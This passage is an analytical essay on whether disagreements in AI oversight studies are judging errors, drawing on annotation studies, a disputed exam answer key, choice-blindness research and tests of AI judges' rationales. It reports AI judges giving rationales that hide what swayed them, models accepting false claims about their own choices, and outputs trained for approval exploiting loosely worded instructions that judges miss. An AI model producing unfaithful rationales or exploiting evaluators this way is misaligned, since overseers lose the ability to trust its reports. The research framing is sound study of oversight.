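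These standards work best on different parts of the problem. The competent reader is the best test of whether the instructions allow a reading, provided that researchers ask whether such a reader *could* take the words that way, not which meaning is most likely. Several independent peers can serve as a rough substitute. The judge's account helps establish which reading the judge held, but it needs support from other evidence. The writer's intention shows what the instruction should have said, which helps in rewriting it. None of the four is needed to work out whether a reading leads to the verdict, since anyone with the facts can apply the reading.

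Even careful use of these standards will leave some cases unresolved. Xu and colleagues note that annotators' explanations help put a disagreement in context but don't fully settle whether it was an error.

### Readings that nobody put into words

Judges rarely begin by defining the terms in their instructions. A judge may read the summary, find it thorough and pass it without thinking about how many months "recent" covers. If judges had to consciously define a term to have a reading of it, hardly any would have one, and researchers would have to reject nearly every defence based on wording. They would then count many judgments as errors even though the instructions allowed more than one reading.

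One reply to this objection is that people can follow a rule without stating it. Holmes remarked that practical people usually leave their main premises "inarticulate". Suppose a judge has reviewed many summaries, failing those that omitted important trials from the past year and passing those that omitted only older ones. We can reasonably say the judge was applying a one-year limit, even if the judge had never put it into words. Such a record can also refute a stated reading. A judge who failed last week's summary for omitting an 18-month-old trial was probably not applying a one-year limit then.

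The reply works only if the verdicts are informative about the disputed case. Suppose the judge failed summaries that omitted trials aged 3, 6 and 9 months, and passed summaries that omitted trials aged 16 and 20 months. Those verdicts fit any age limit from 9 months up to just under 16. The harmful trial was 14 months old, so omitting it would be acceptable under a 12-month limit but not under a 15-month one. The judge may have had no settled view about trials of that age.

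A pattern in a judge's verdicts can also come from something other than a reading of the instructions. If the judge's search tool lists the newest trials first and the judge looks only at the first page, the judge will notice missing new trials and overlook missing old ones. The verdicts may look the same as those of a judge applying a one-year limit. But on learning about an older trial, the judge applying the limit would set it aside as too old, while the judge who checked only the first page would realise that the summary had left something out. Researchers may not be able to tell from past verdicts alone which kind of judge they have.

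A judge can hold a reading of the instructions without stating it, but the reading has to be definite enough to decide the disputed case. When the evidence doesn't show whether it was that definite, researchers can record the case as undetermined, since they have no good reason to call it either an error or a defensible reading. They can then report the error rate as a range. If a study of 1,000 verdicts finds 40 clear errors and 30 undetermined cases, its error rate is between 4% and 7%.

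## What second looks at recorded disagreement have found

Estimating an excuse rate requires going back to recorded disagreements and working out which were errors. The best-documented attempts come from outside oversight research. Annotators have reviewed their own answers about pairs of sentences, and researchers have assigned causes to other people's disagreements in rating chatbot replies. Outside experts have also challenged the official answers to an exam for AI systems, and the question writers replied.

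### Annotators who reviewed their own answers

In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences "true", "false" or "neither", and reviewed the explanations for the labels at least a month later. The pairs came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so disagreement was bound to be common. The four were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, and each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

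Annotators could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote 1,933 explanations. In the second round, all four annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgements. In the table, a label counts once per pair, however many annotators gave it.

| | "True" | "False" | "Neither" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written | 554 | 402 | 977 | 1,933 |
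| Explanations that their author still accepted | 467 | 329 | 916 | 1,712 |
| Explanations that at least two of the other three accepted | 446 | 296 | 859 | 1,601 |
| Different labels given | 263 | 212 | 403 | 878 |
| Labels that at least one author still stood by | 210 | 159 | 380 | 749 |

Annotators no longer accepted 221 (11.4%) of their own explanations, and their peers did not accept 332 (17.2%). The 221 include some that the annotator only marked "I don't know", and a few of these accompanied correct answers. In one such case, the first sentence of a pair described people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second said that the Jesuits had helped to convert them. All four annotators answered "false", but one had explained this only by saying that "they did not try to expand their territory", and later wasn't sure that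 the explanation made sense.

The same pair also produced an obvious error. One annotator gave "true" as an additional label, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to a different pair. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected the explanation.

This study counts a label as an error only if no annotator who gave it still stands by it, so a weak explanation alone doesn't make a label an error. By that rule, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The rate was 25% for "false", 20% for "true" and only 6% for "neither". "Neither" is probably the easiest answer to defend a month later, because the annotator only has to point to something that the first sentence leaves out.

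The paper also reports that 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) were "self-identified as errors". These can't all be pairs with an erroneous label, because there were only 129 erroneous labels in total. They are probably the pairs on which at least one annotator no longer accepted one of their own explanations, which is a much weaker condition than having an erroneous label.

### How much disagreement was left

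Much of the disagreement remained after the annotators had withdrawn answers. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and to 1.28 when the researchers kept only the answers that peers accepted. If every pair kept at least one label, the annotators' own review removed about a third of the labels beyond the first, and keeping only peer-accepted answers removed just over 60% of them. The disagreement therefore included many errors, but also differing answers that neither the annotators nor their peers recognised as mistakes.

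Agreement between the annotators also rose, from 0.35 to 0.50 without the answers they had withdrawn, and to 0.69 with only the answers that their peers accepted. On this scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that apparent variation often conceals errors. The rise in agreement is weak evidence for this, because people are more likely to reject an explanation for an answer they did not give. Removing unpopular answers will then raise agreement whether or not they were mistakes, much as dropping excused cases did in the invented study of 1,000 verdicts.

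### Errors that peers would have excused

Researchers who can't ask a judge to reconsider may instead ask other people whether the judge's reading was reasonable. The sentence data give a rough idea of how many errors this would let through. Authors withdrew 61 of their own explanations for "neither", and the published counts imply that at least two of the three peers accepted 35 of them. If all 61 were errors, letting the peers decide would excuse 57% of them. Peers were stricter about "true" and "false", where they rejected most of the explanations that authors had withdrawn.

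The 57% figure is rough because some authors may have withdrawn sound answers after reading the others' explanations. Authors also stood by 92 explanations for "neither" that their peers did not accept, and some of these may be errors the authors never recognised.

In the item about the price of newspaper preprints, two peers accepted an answer that its author had withdrawn, which shows how peers can come to defend a mistake. One of them had answered "neither" to the same item, correctly reasoning that the text gives no maximum price, and so had accepted an explanation that conflicted with their own. The peers only had to judge whether an explanation made sense for its label, and people may agree that it does without believing the label is right. An oversight study that asked peers whether a judge's reading "makes sense" would set a similarly low standard.

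Looking for unusual answers is not a reliable way to find errors either. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried several ways of ranking the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. A random choice of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors. The 100 labels least popular with a separate group of 100 crowd workers contained 35, and the 100 that peers had accepted least often contained 47. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, found 46 after reading the explanations. With each of these methods, at least 89 of the 100 labels were either errors or valid answers to a pair that had several valid answers. The methods were good at finding answers that few people shared, but could not reliably separate mistakes from minority readings.

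### Differences between annotators

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to estimate how much of the disagreement came from the items and how much from the people. They counted an answer as wrong by a shared standard if it differed from the consensus, which was the label with the most accepted explanations, and as wrong by a personal standard if the person who gave it later rejected the explanation.

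The two standards gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds of an error by the shared standard were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, while the odds of an error by the personal standard were about a third lower. For a typical annotator, these estimates imply error rates by the shared standard of about 35% on ambiguous items and 6% on others, and by the personal standard of about 6% and 8%. Annotators seem to have disagreed with the consensus mostly on ambiguous items, and to have stood by their answers when they did.

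Much of this contrast follows from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They counted an item as ambiguous if more than one of its labels had an explanation that at least one annotator accepted. If one annotator departs from the consensus on an otherwise clear item and later stands by the answer, the item becomes ambiguous. If the annotator withdraws the answer and nobody else accepts it, the item remains unambiguous. The definition therefore places dissenting answers that annotators stood by among the ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure comes from the annotations and doesn't show that ambiguity causes error.

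Another problem with their shared standard is that each answer enters the analysis twice, and the second version counts an answer that differed from the consensus as correct if the person who gave it had rejected the explanation. This ignores the withdrawn mistake and probably makes the unambiguous items appear to have fewer errors than they did.

The results about the annotators don't depend on the definition of ambiguity. The rate of withdrawn answers varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. The estimates imply that an average annotator would withdraw about 7% of answers, compared with about 21% for one who is one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for one who is one standard deviation less so. The annotators also differed in how strictly they judged explanations in general. The average annotator accepted about 90%, compared with 76% for one who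 is one standard deviation stricter and 97% for one who is one standard deviation more lenient.

These estimates are imprecise because there were only four annotators, but they affect how far anyone can generalise from the overall figure of 11.4%. That figure depends partly on how readily these four people admitted mistakes, and another four might have withdrawn half as many judgments or twice as many. If an oversight study compared two methods by measuring error this way, the method with the more self-critical judges would look worse.

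Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects systematic differences between people more than random noise. But a systematic difference can still be a mistake. They point out that two annotators may regularly agree because they share a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences.

### Causes assigned by researchers

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, which they collect by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did not measure annotation error in such data, but Xu and colleagues cite it for the claim that fewer than 25% of the disagreements in two preference datasets should count as pure annotation error. That claim appears to support a more generous view of disagreement. Xu and colleagues want researchers to preserve legitimate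 disagreement as valuable in itself, and not only as a useful signal.

Zhang and colleagues examined two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of replies, mostly to requests from real users. Three to five people had rated each pair. These raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone was nearly indifferent. The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 random disagreements in each collection. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 disagreements from each collection, and their classifications agreed moderately well.

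| Cause (one disagreement may have several) | First dataset (MultiPref) | Second dataset (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes concern replies that refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues state that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or unclear requests influenced over 75% of them. The figure of "fewer than 25%" may be the remainder after subtracting that 75%, or it may come from the last row of the table, but in either case it is not a count of annotators' mistakes.

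The errors in the last row are faults in the chatbots' replies, such as invented facts. Annotators may have disagreed because some missed the fault, which would be a judging error, or because they noticed it but differed over how much it mattered. The table doesn't separate the two. No other category covers annotators' misreading, carelessness or failure to check.

A disagreement over style may also involve a missed error. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one reply offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred this reply might have liked its layout and also missed the error.

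The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the requests and replies, without asking the annotators for their reasons. Two replies nearly always differ in length, so length can nearly always be offered as an explanation, even if it didn't decide anyone's choice. An annotator could reasonably interpret "better" as favouring the shorter reply, but the classification can't show that any annotator did. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected annotators' explanations at the time of labelling because an explanation that someone else supplies later may not be the annotator's own.

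Many of the disagreements were still plausibly legitimate. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One reply described what such a server is for, and the other imitated its command prompt. Another user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and received one answer of 53 words and another of 356. People can prefer either reply in each pair without making a mistake. The study doesn't report how many disagreements did involve a mistake.

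Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with AI judges keep only the items on which people largely agree. They used a model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark, then read them. For 21 of the prompts, one system had refused a request that another had carried out. Eight were unclear requests, and at least 21 fit neither description. Dropping all 50 would remove the unclear requests, but also any prompts that divided people because some people had missed an error.

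### Why the two sets of figures differ

The figures for sentences and for chatbot replies measure different things. The 14.7% is a share of all the labels, including those every annotator gave, on items the researchers chose because people had disagreed about them. The 25% is meant to be a share of disagreements only, on fairly ordinary requests. The tasks also differ in how often they have a right answer. Whether one sentence follows from another often has a factual answer once the meaning of the words is clear, but there may be no fact about which of two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better.

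"Error" also means different things in the two studies. For the sentences, it is an answer that the person who gave it no longer defends, while for the replies it is a fault in the chatbot's text, which annotators may or may not have noticed. Oversight of open-ended work combines both kinds of task, since a research report contains claims that are true or false as well as choices of emphasis and style on which experts can reasonably differ. Neither figure is a good guide to how many disagreements about such a report would be judging errors.

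### A disputed answer key

A second look can also show that the reference verdict was wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it to test AI systems, with contributions from nearly 1,000 experts. The rules required precise, unambiguous questions with answers that experts in the field would accept, and banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretation. Contributors could win a share of $500,000 in prizes and become co-authors of the paper.

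The organisers accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. This kept out easy questions, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 questions and leaves 190 sound ones, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate therefore rises from 5% among the submissions to about 21% in the exam.

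Expert reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a full solution if it took more than five minutes. After releasing the exam, the organisers offered rewards to people who reported errors, and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Phan and colleagues published their own disagreement rates in a later version of their paper.

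| Source | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence directly contradicted the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagreed | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts still disagreed after a fuller review | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | The whole public exam | Experts still disagreed after the authors could reply | 15.4% |

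The two sides were closer on the facts than the headline figures of 29% and 18% suggest. Changing only the rule for counting objections raised Phan and colleagues' rate from 18% to 25%. The higher figure counts every question to which a single reviewer objected, which they describe as close to FutureHouse's method. The 15.4% came after two audits of 200 questions each, and the organisers removed or revised imprecise questions between the two. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five points either way.

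### Wrong answers and open questions

FutureHouse called the contested answers "likely wrong", while Phan and colleagues called their own figures an "expert disagreement rate" and noted that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. Their term leaves open whether the official answer is wrong or the question has more than one acceptable answer. Either would be a defect under the exam's rules, which required each question to have an unambiguous answer that experts accept. The distinction matters because a wrong answer needs correcting, whereas an ambiguous question needs rewriting.

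FutureHouse published examples of both kinds of problem. One question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, with an American pharmaceutical standard cited as the source. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. If they are right, the official answer is an error, since no other reading of the question makes it correct.

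Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to be noble, and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases. The official answer is correct if "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table and atoms made in a laboratory count as terrestrial matter, but not if the words have the meaning a geochemist would expect. The disagreement is at least partly about wording, the kind of dispute the submission rules were meant to prevent.

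Phan and colleagues also explained that some contributors used multiple-choice questions to ask for the "most plausible" of the options, and that reviewers had to understand this to judge the answers fairly. This is a reasonable defence of multiple-choice questions, because people who take such tests normally choose the best option available, even if none is perfect. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring specific, unambiguous answers, or with the instructions to the exam's automatic grader, which described each official answer as "precise and unambiguous". Only 24% of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, and the explanation can't defend an exact answer to one of the others, such as "1 hour".

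Contributors had to submit a detailed solution with each question, so it is possible to check what some of them intended. One multiple-choice question asked what adult snakeflies, a kind of insect, "have been recorded feeding on", and the official answer was nectar. The contributor's solution ruled out several options because they exist only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies, so the contributor was partly choosing the best remaining option from the start. But the solution also claimed that several papers had recorded snakeflies feeding on nectar, and FutureHouse could not find any. If no such papers exist, the question has no correct answer that FutureHouse could confirm, and asking for the "most plausible" option changes the question.

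### The case for several reviewers

Phan and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on one dissenting expert. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper or a basic concept, that confirmed the official answer. At least one reviewer objected to 25% of the questions, but the figure fell to 18% after fuller review, which implies that more than a quarter of the disputed questions survived. An oversight study that takes its reference verdicts from a single expert, as many small studies do, could be wrong about a similar share of the errors it attributes to judges.

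They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them. This is a fair reply to a reviewer who finds no support for an answer, but it is less convincing when published evidence contradicts the answer. Also, if only the contributor has seen the evidence, other experts can't distinguish a new discovery from a mistake.

The review process also let the question's author answer the objections. An author may supply an old paper that settles the matter, and it is equally good evidence whoever finds it. But the authors had a stake in the result and knew the objections before they replied. The 18% rate does not separate objections that failed because of new evidence from those that failed because the author explained what the question had meant. The true share of defective questions in that subset could therefore be nearer to 25%,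 or higher if reviewers missed errors they lacked the knowledge to find.

Unlike excuses for judges' mistakes, errors in an oversight study's answer key can make judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 18% of the questions. A judge who makes no mistakes will disagree with the key on those questions, and the researchers will record an 18% error rate. If they notice that the judge has a reasonable case, they may attribute the disagreements to interpretation and fail to correct the key.

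Reference verdicts may also change after a study has used them. Phan and colleagues promised a regularly updated version of the exam, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately verified and revised the exam in Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* project. A judge's recorded errors can now depend on which version the researchers used.

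## Why a reason given after the verdict proves little

In one version of the drug example, the summary covers only the past 12 months. The experts object that it leaves out the harmful trial from 14 months ago, and the judge replies that "recent" meant the past year. The wording permits a one-year limit and the summary passes under it, so the defence succeeds if the judge was applying that limit when reaching the verdict. The reply is some evidence of this, but its strength depends on how often a judge who had missed the trial would say the same thing.

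Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which updates the odds that the judge made an error:

odds of error afterwards = odds of error beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the judge erred ÷ chance of the evidence if the judge held the reading)

Suppose a judging error and a true difference are equally likely at the start, and a clever defender can find an open reading for 90% of errors and 100% of true differences. The ratio is 0.9, so finding an open reading lowers the probability of error only from 50% to 47%. Now suppose the stated reading contradicts the judge's other verdicts in 60% of errors and 10% of true differences. The ratio is 6, so a contradiction raises the probability of error from 50% to 86%. All percentages here and in the table are illustrative.

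| Evidence | Share of errors that have it | Share of true differences that have it | Probability of error, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can find an open reading | 90% | 100% | 47% |
| The judge offers the reading when challenged | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| The judge's notes from before the challenge state the reading | 4% | 40% | 9% |
| The reading contradicts the judge's other verdicts | 60% | 10% | 86% |

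A study that excused a judge whenever someone found an open reading would excuse 90% of errors. In the invented example of 1,000 verdicts, with 120 errors and 80 true differences of interpretation, this method would count only 12 errors, giving an error rate of 1.2% instead of 12%.

If a colleague and a language model propose the same past-year reading as the judge, the evidence is still weak. All three know what people commonly mean by "recent", so researchers can't multiply the ratios as if these were independent observations. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds about where they were, so it doesn't count against the judge either.

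### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't look back and see what decided them, which would make a judge's own explanation much weaker evidence. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

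In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

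People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet, but 55% said the noise had lowered at least one rating. A judge who says the word "recent" decided the verdict could be making the same kind of mistake.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a decision, rather than remembering how they decided. In support, they found that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as its participants had reported. If this applies to judges, a judge's explanation is little better than a defender's guess. The judge need not be lying. Psychologists and philosophers call it confabulation when someone asked for a reason answers without knowing the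 answer and without meaning to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* applies this definition to the stocking study.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some studies the reasons people gave may have mattered more than the influence under test. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their studies used unsuitable statistical tests. According to *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, Ericsson and Simon took the opposing side in 1984, arguing that verbal reports are a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data.

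The best recent evidence on that side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each respect, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. When other people saw all of a participant's choices and were paid to estimate the weights accurately, their correlations were lower than the participant's by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

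So people seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer, and a judge's account deserves more weight than a defender's. But these participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and nobody was challenging them. They described a general policy over 100 similar choices, whereas a judge under challenge has to explain a single choice. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported the whole method they had used to combine the weights.

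### Defending a choice one never made

The stocking study shows that a group of people misreported their reasons, but not which of them did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who did. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

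Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included swaps mentioned afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, while others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face they were shown was solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored all of them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of swapped and real choices. In this experiment, the likelihood ratio for a confident, detailed explanation was therefore about 1.

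Psychologists call this effect choice blindness, and later experiments found it at varying rates. Researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. When Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just tasted or smelled, the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes to ratings they had given.

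"Blindness" may be too strong a word. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils and concluded that many people notice the swap but don't report it. This doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy, because someone who notices the swap and explains the choice anyway is still giving a reason for a choice they didn't make.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to ratings of AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. For four of each worker's pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen a reply explaining that people once associated the planet Venus, the "morning star", with the Devil. The page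 then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The page showed only one reply, so workers had nothing to compare it with, and some may have noticed the swap without bothering to object. Nine workers described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not reported any swaps. These experiments show how easily people who rate AI outputs can give a reason that played no part in their decision. They don't suggest that judges in oversight studies forget their verdicts, since a judge normally knows which verdict is under discussion.

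### Reasons recorded with the verdict

A judge who writes down a reason along with the verdict doesn't yet know that the experts will disagree, or which trial they will point to. A judge who has missed the harmful trial therefore has no motive to mention a one-year limit and would seldom do so by chance, which is why notes made before the challenge get so much weight in the table. The absence of a note is much weaker evidence, because most judges don't define their terms. On the table's figures, there would be no such note in 96% of errors and 60% of true differences, so its absence raises the probability of error only from 50% to 62%.

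Once the experts' objections have shown what needs defending, the judge can choose an interpretation that defends it. The annotators who reviewed their own explanations of sentence pairs could at least see what they had originally written. Knowing the outcome can also mislead the people who review a judge, because a mistake looks more obvious once someone has pointed it out.

A judge who writes down a reason before seeing an objection can't fit the reason to it, but may still have reached the verdict in some other way. The people choosing stockings, for example, gave their reasons right after choosing, when nobody had criticised the choice.

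*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows how an oversight judge can sincerely collect reasons for a wrong verdict. In the study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and stated their confidence again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement. Half of them also received GPT-4's research suggestions for checking its answer.

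GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants ended up right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. In both groups, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Participants also summarised their reasoning on each question. Many had become more confident because they found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One who accepted a wrong answer "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Another found the legal question too hard and sided with the AI because it was usually right. These honest accounts of poor checking would be useful to anyone investigating the errors. Recchia and colleagues print four examples from wrong answers, and none mentions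 a different reading of the question, but the researchers chose them to illustrate confirmation bias.

A judge of the drug summary could make the same mistake by confirming that the trials it cites exist and never finding the one it omits. The judge's notes would then record a sincere check that found no problem. If the judge later mentioned a one-year limit, the notes would neither support nor contradict it.

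Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam-question experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either alone. Participants exchanged fewer messages with the assistant on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). This fits with participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI, though harder questions could also have prompted longer conversations. Judges who defer this way can still give a reason about the content when asked.

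The study tested two simple methods with non-expert judges and an old model, and the researchers state that the results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which showing people arguments for both answers did improve accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

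### Reasons written by AI judges

AI judges usually write a rationale with each verdict, so researchers usually have a reason recorded at the time. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested faithfulness by attaching false labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapping the labels. A faithful judge should either ignore the labels or mention them.

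Swapping the date labels on the answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer to factual questions by 30 percentage points, but it never mentioned the dates in its rationales. On creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of their rationales for factual questions but in almost none for creative writing, where the swap still changed their rates by about 30 points. A recent date may be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better. All six models in the study are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

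The output format in that study put the choice before the reason, but asking the judge to reason first may not be enough to fix the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models comparing summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases of similar quality. The judges first saw false labels stating which summary came from a language model, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference. When they had to write notes with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries from those notes alone without editing the notes, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

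Putting the reasons first didn't help much unless the judge also had to stick to them. The paper gives no margins of error. Tapwal and colleagues accept that resisting irrelevant labels is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one. A judge could select biased quotations and then follow them consistently.

An AI judge asked later for its reasons also has no record of its decision beyond the text it can still see. Wu told fifteen models, without any pressure, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, and asked them to explain why. When the models could still see their original reasoning, nine of them accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. When they could see only their choice, four models accepted it significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted it in either condition.

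*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes close to addressing the question of the missing trial. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led the model to omit an expected item from a list, then asked it why it had not mentioned the item. They sorted the replies by whether the model disclosed the hint's influence, fabricated another reason or evaded the question. The models tended not to disclose the influence, as the title indicates.

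Telling the judge that experts disagree before asking for its reasons may distort the answer further. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges of other agents' work changed their verdicts when told what the right verdict was, and the effect was largest when the claim was attributed to an expert in the field.

Researchers might ask another AI model to check whether an explanation is sound, but the result depends heavily on what they ask it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why a request had been refused. An explanation counted as good if it named facts that, if changed, would have got the request allowed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated good explanations from bad ones only slightly better than chance (0.56 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is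 chance and 1 is perfect). When asked whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8 scored only 0.67.

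## How outputs trained for approval take advantage of open wording

Judges in an oversight study often see the work of a model already trained on the approval of similar judges. An optimised output is one produced by training or selection for approval. Training reduces the kinds of output that judges reject, so the mistakes left in optimised outputs are mostly ones that judges miss. Loose wording can excuse some of these mistakes.

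A wrong output is coverable if the instructions leave open some reading under which it would pass. For example, the drug summary that covers only the past 12 months is coverable, because it passes under a one-year limit. The argument below concerns judges who approve such a summary without applying that limit, for example because their search missed the harmful trial. It has three premises:

1. Judges mistakenly approve some coverable outputs.
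2. Training on approval makes a kind of output more common if judges approve it more often than they approve outputs in general.
3. Judges approve coverable outputs more often than they approve outputs in general.

Training for approval makes wrong outputs that can be defended as an interpretation of the instruction more common if three things are true: judges sometimes approve wrong outputs, training makes the kinds of output they approve more common, and judges approve these defensible outputs more often than other wrong ones. Few people would dispute the first two. The third is less obvious, but one reason to expect it is that judges can check for a fault that the wording clearly forbids. If the instruction says "past two years", leaving out a 14-month-old trial plainly breaks it, but "recent" gives the judge no date to check against.

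### Ten rounds of training

Suppose a model's outputs are at first 10% right, 80% plainly wrong and 10% wrong but coverable. Judges approve 90% of the right outputs, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the coverable ones. In each round of training, the developers adjust how common each kind of output is according to how often judges approved it:

new share = old share × approval rate for that kind ÷ average approval rate

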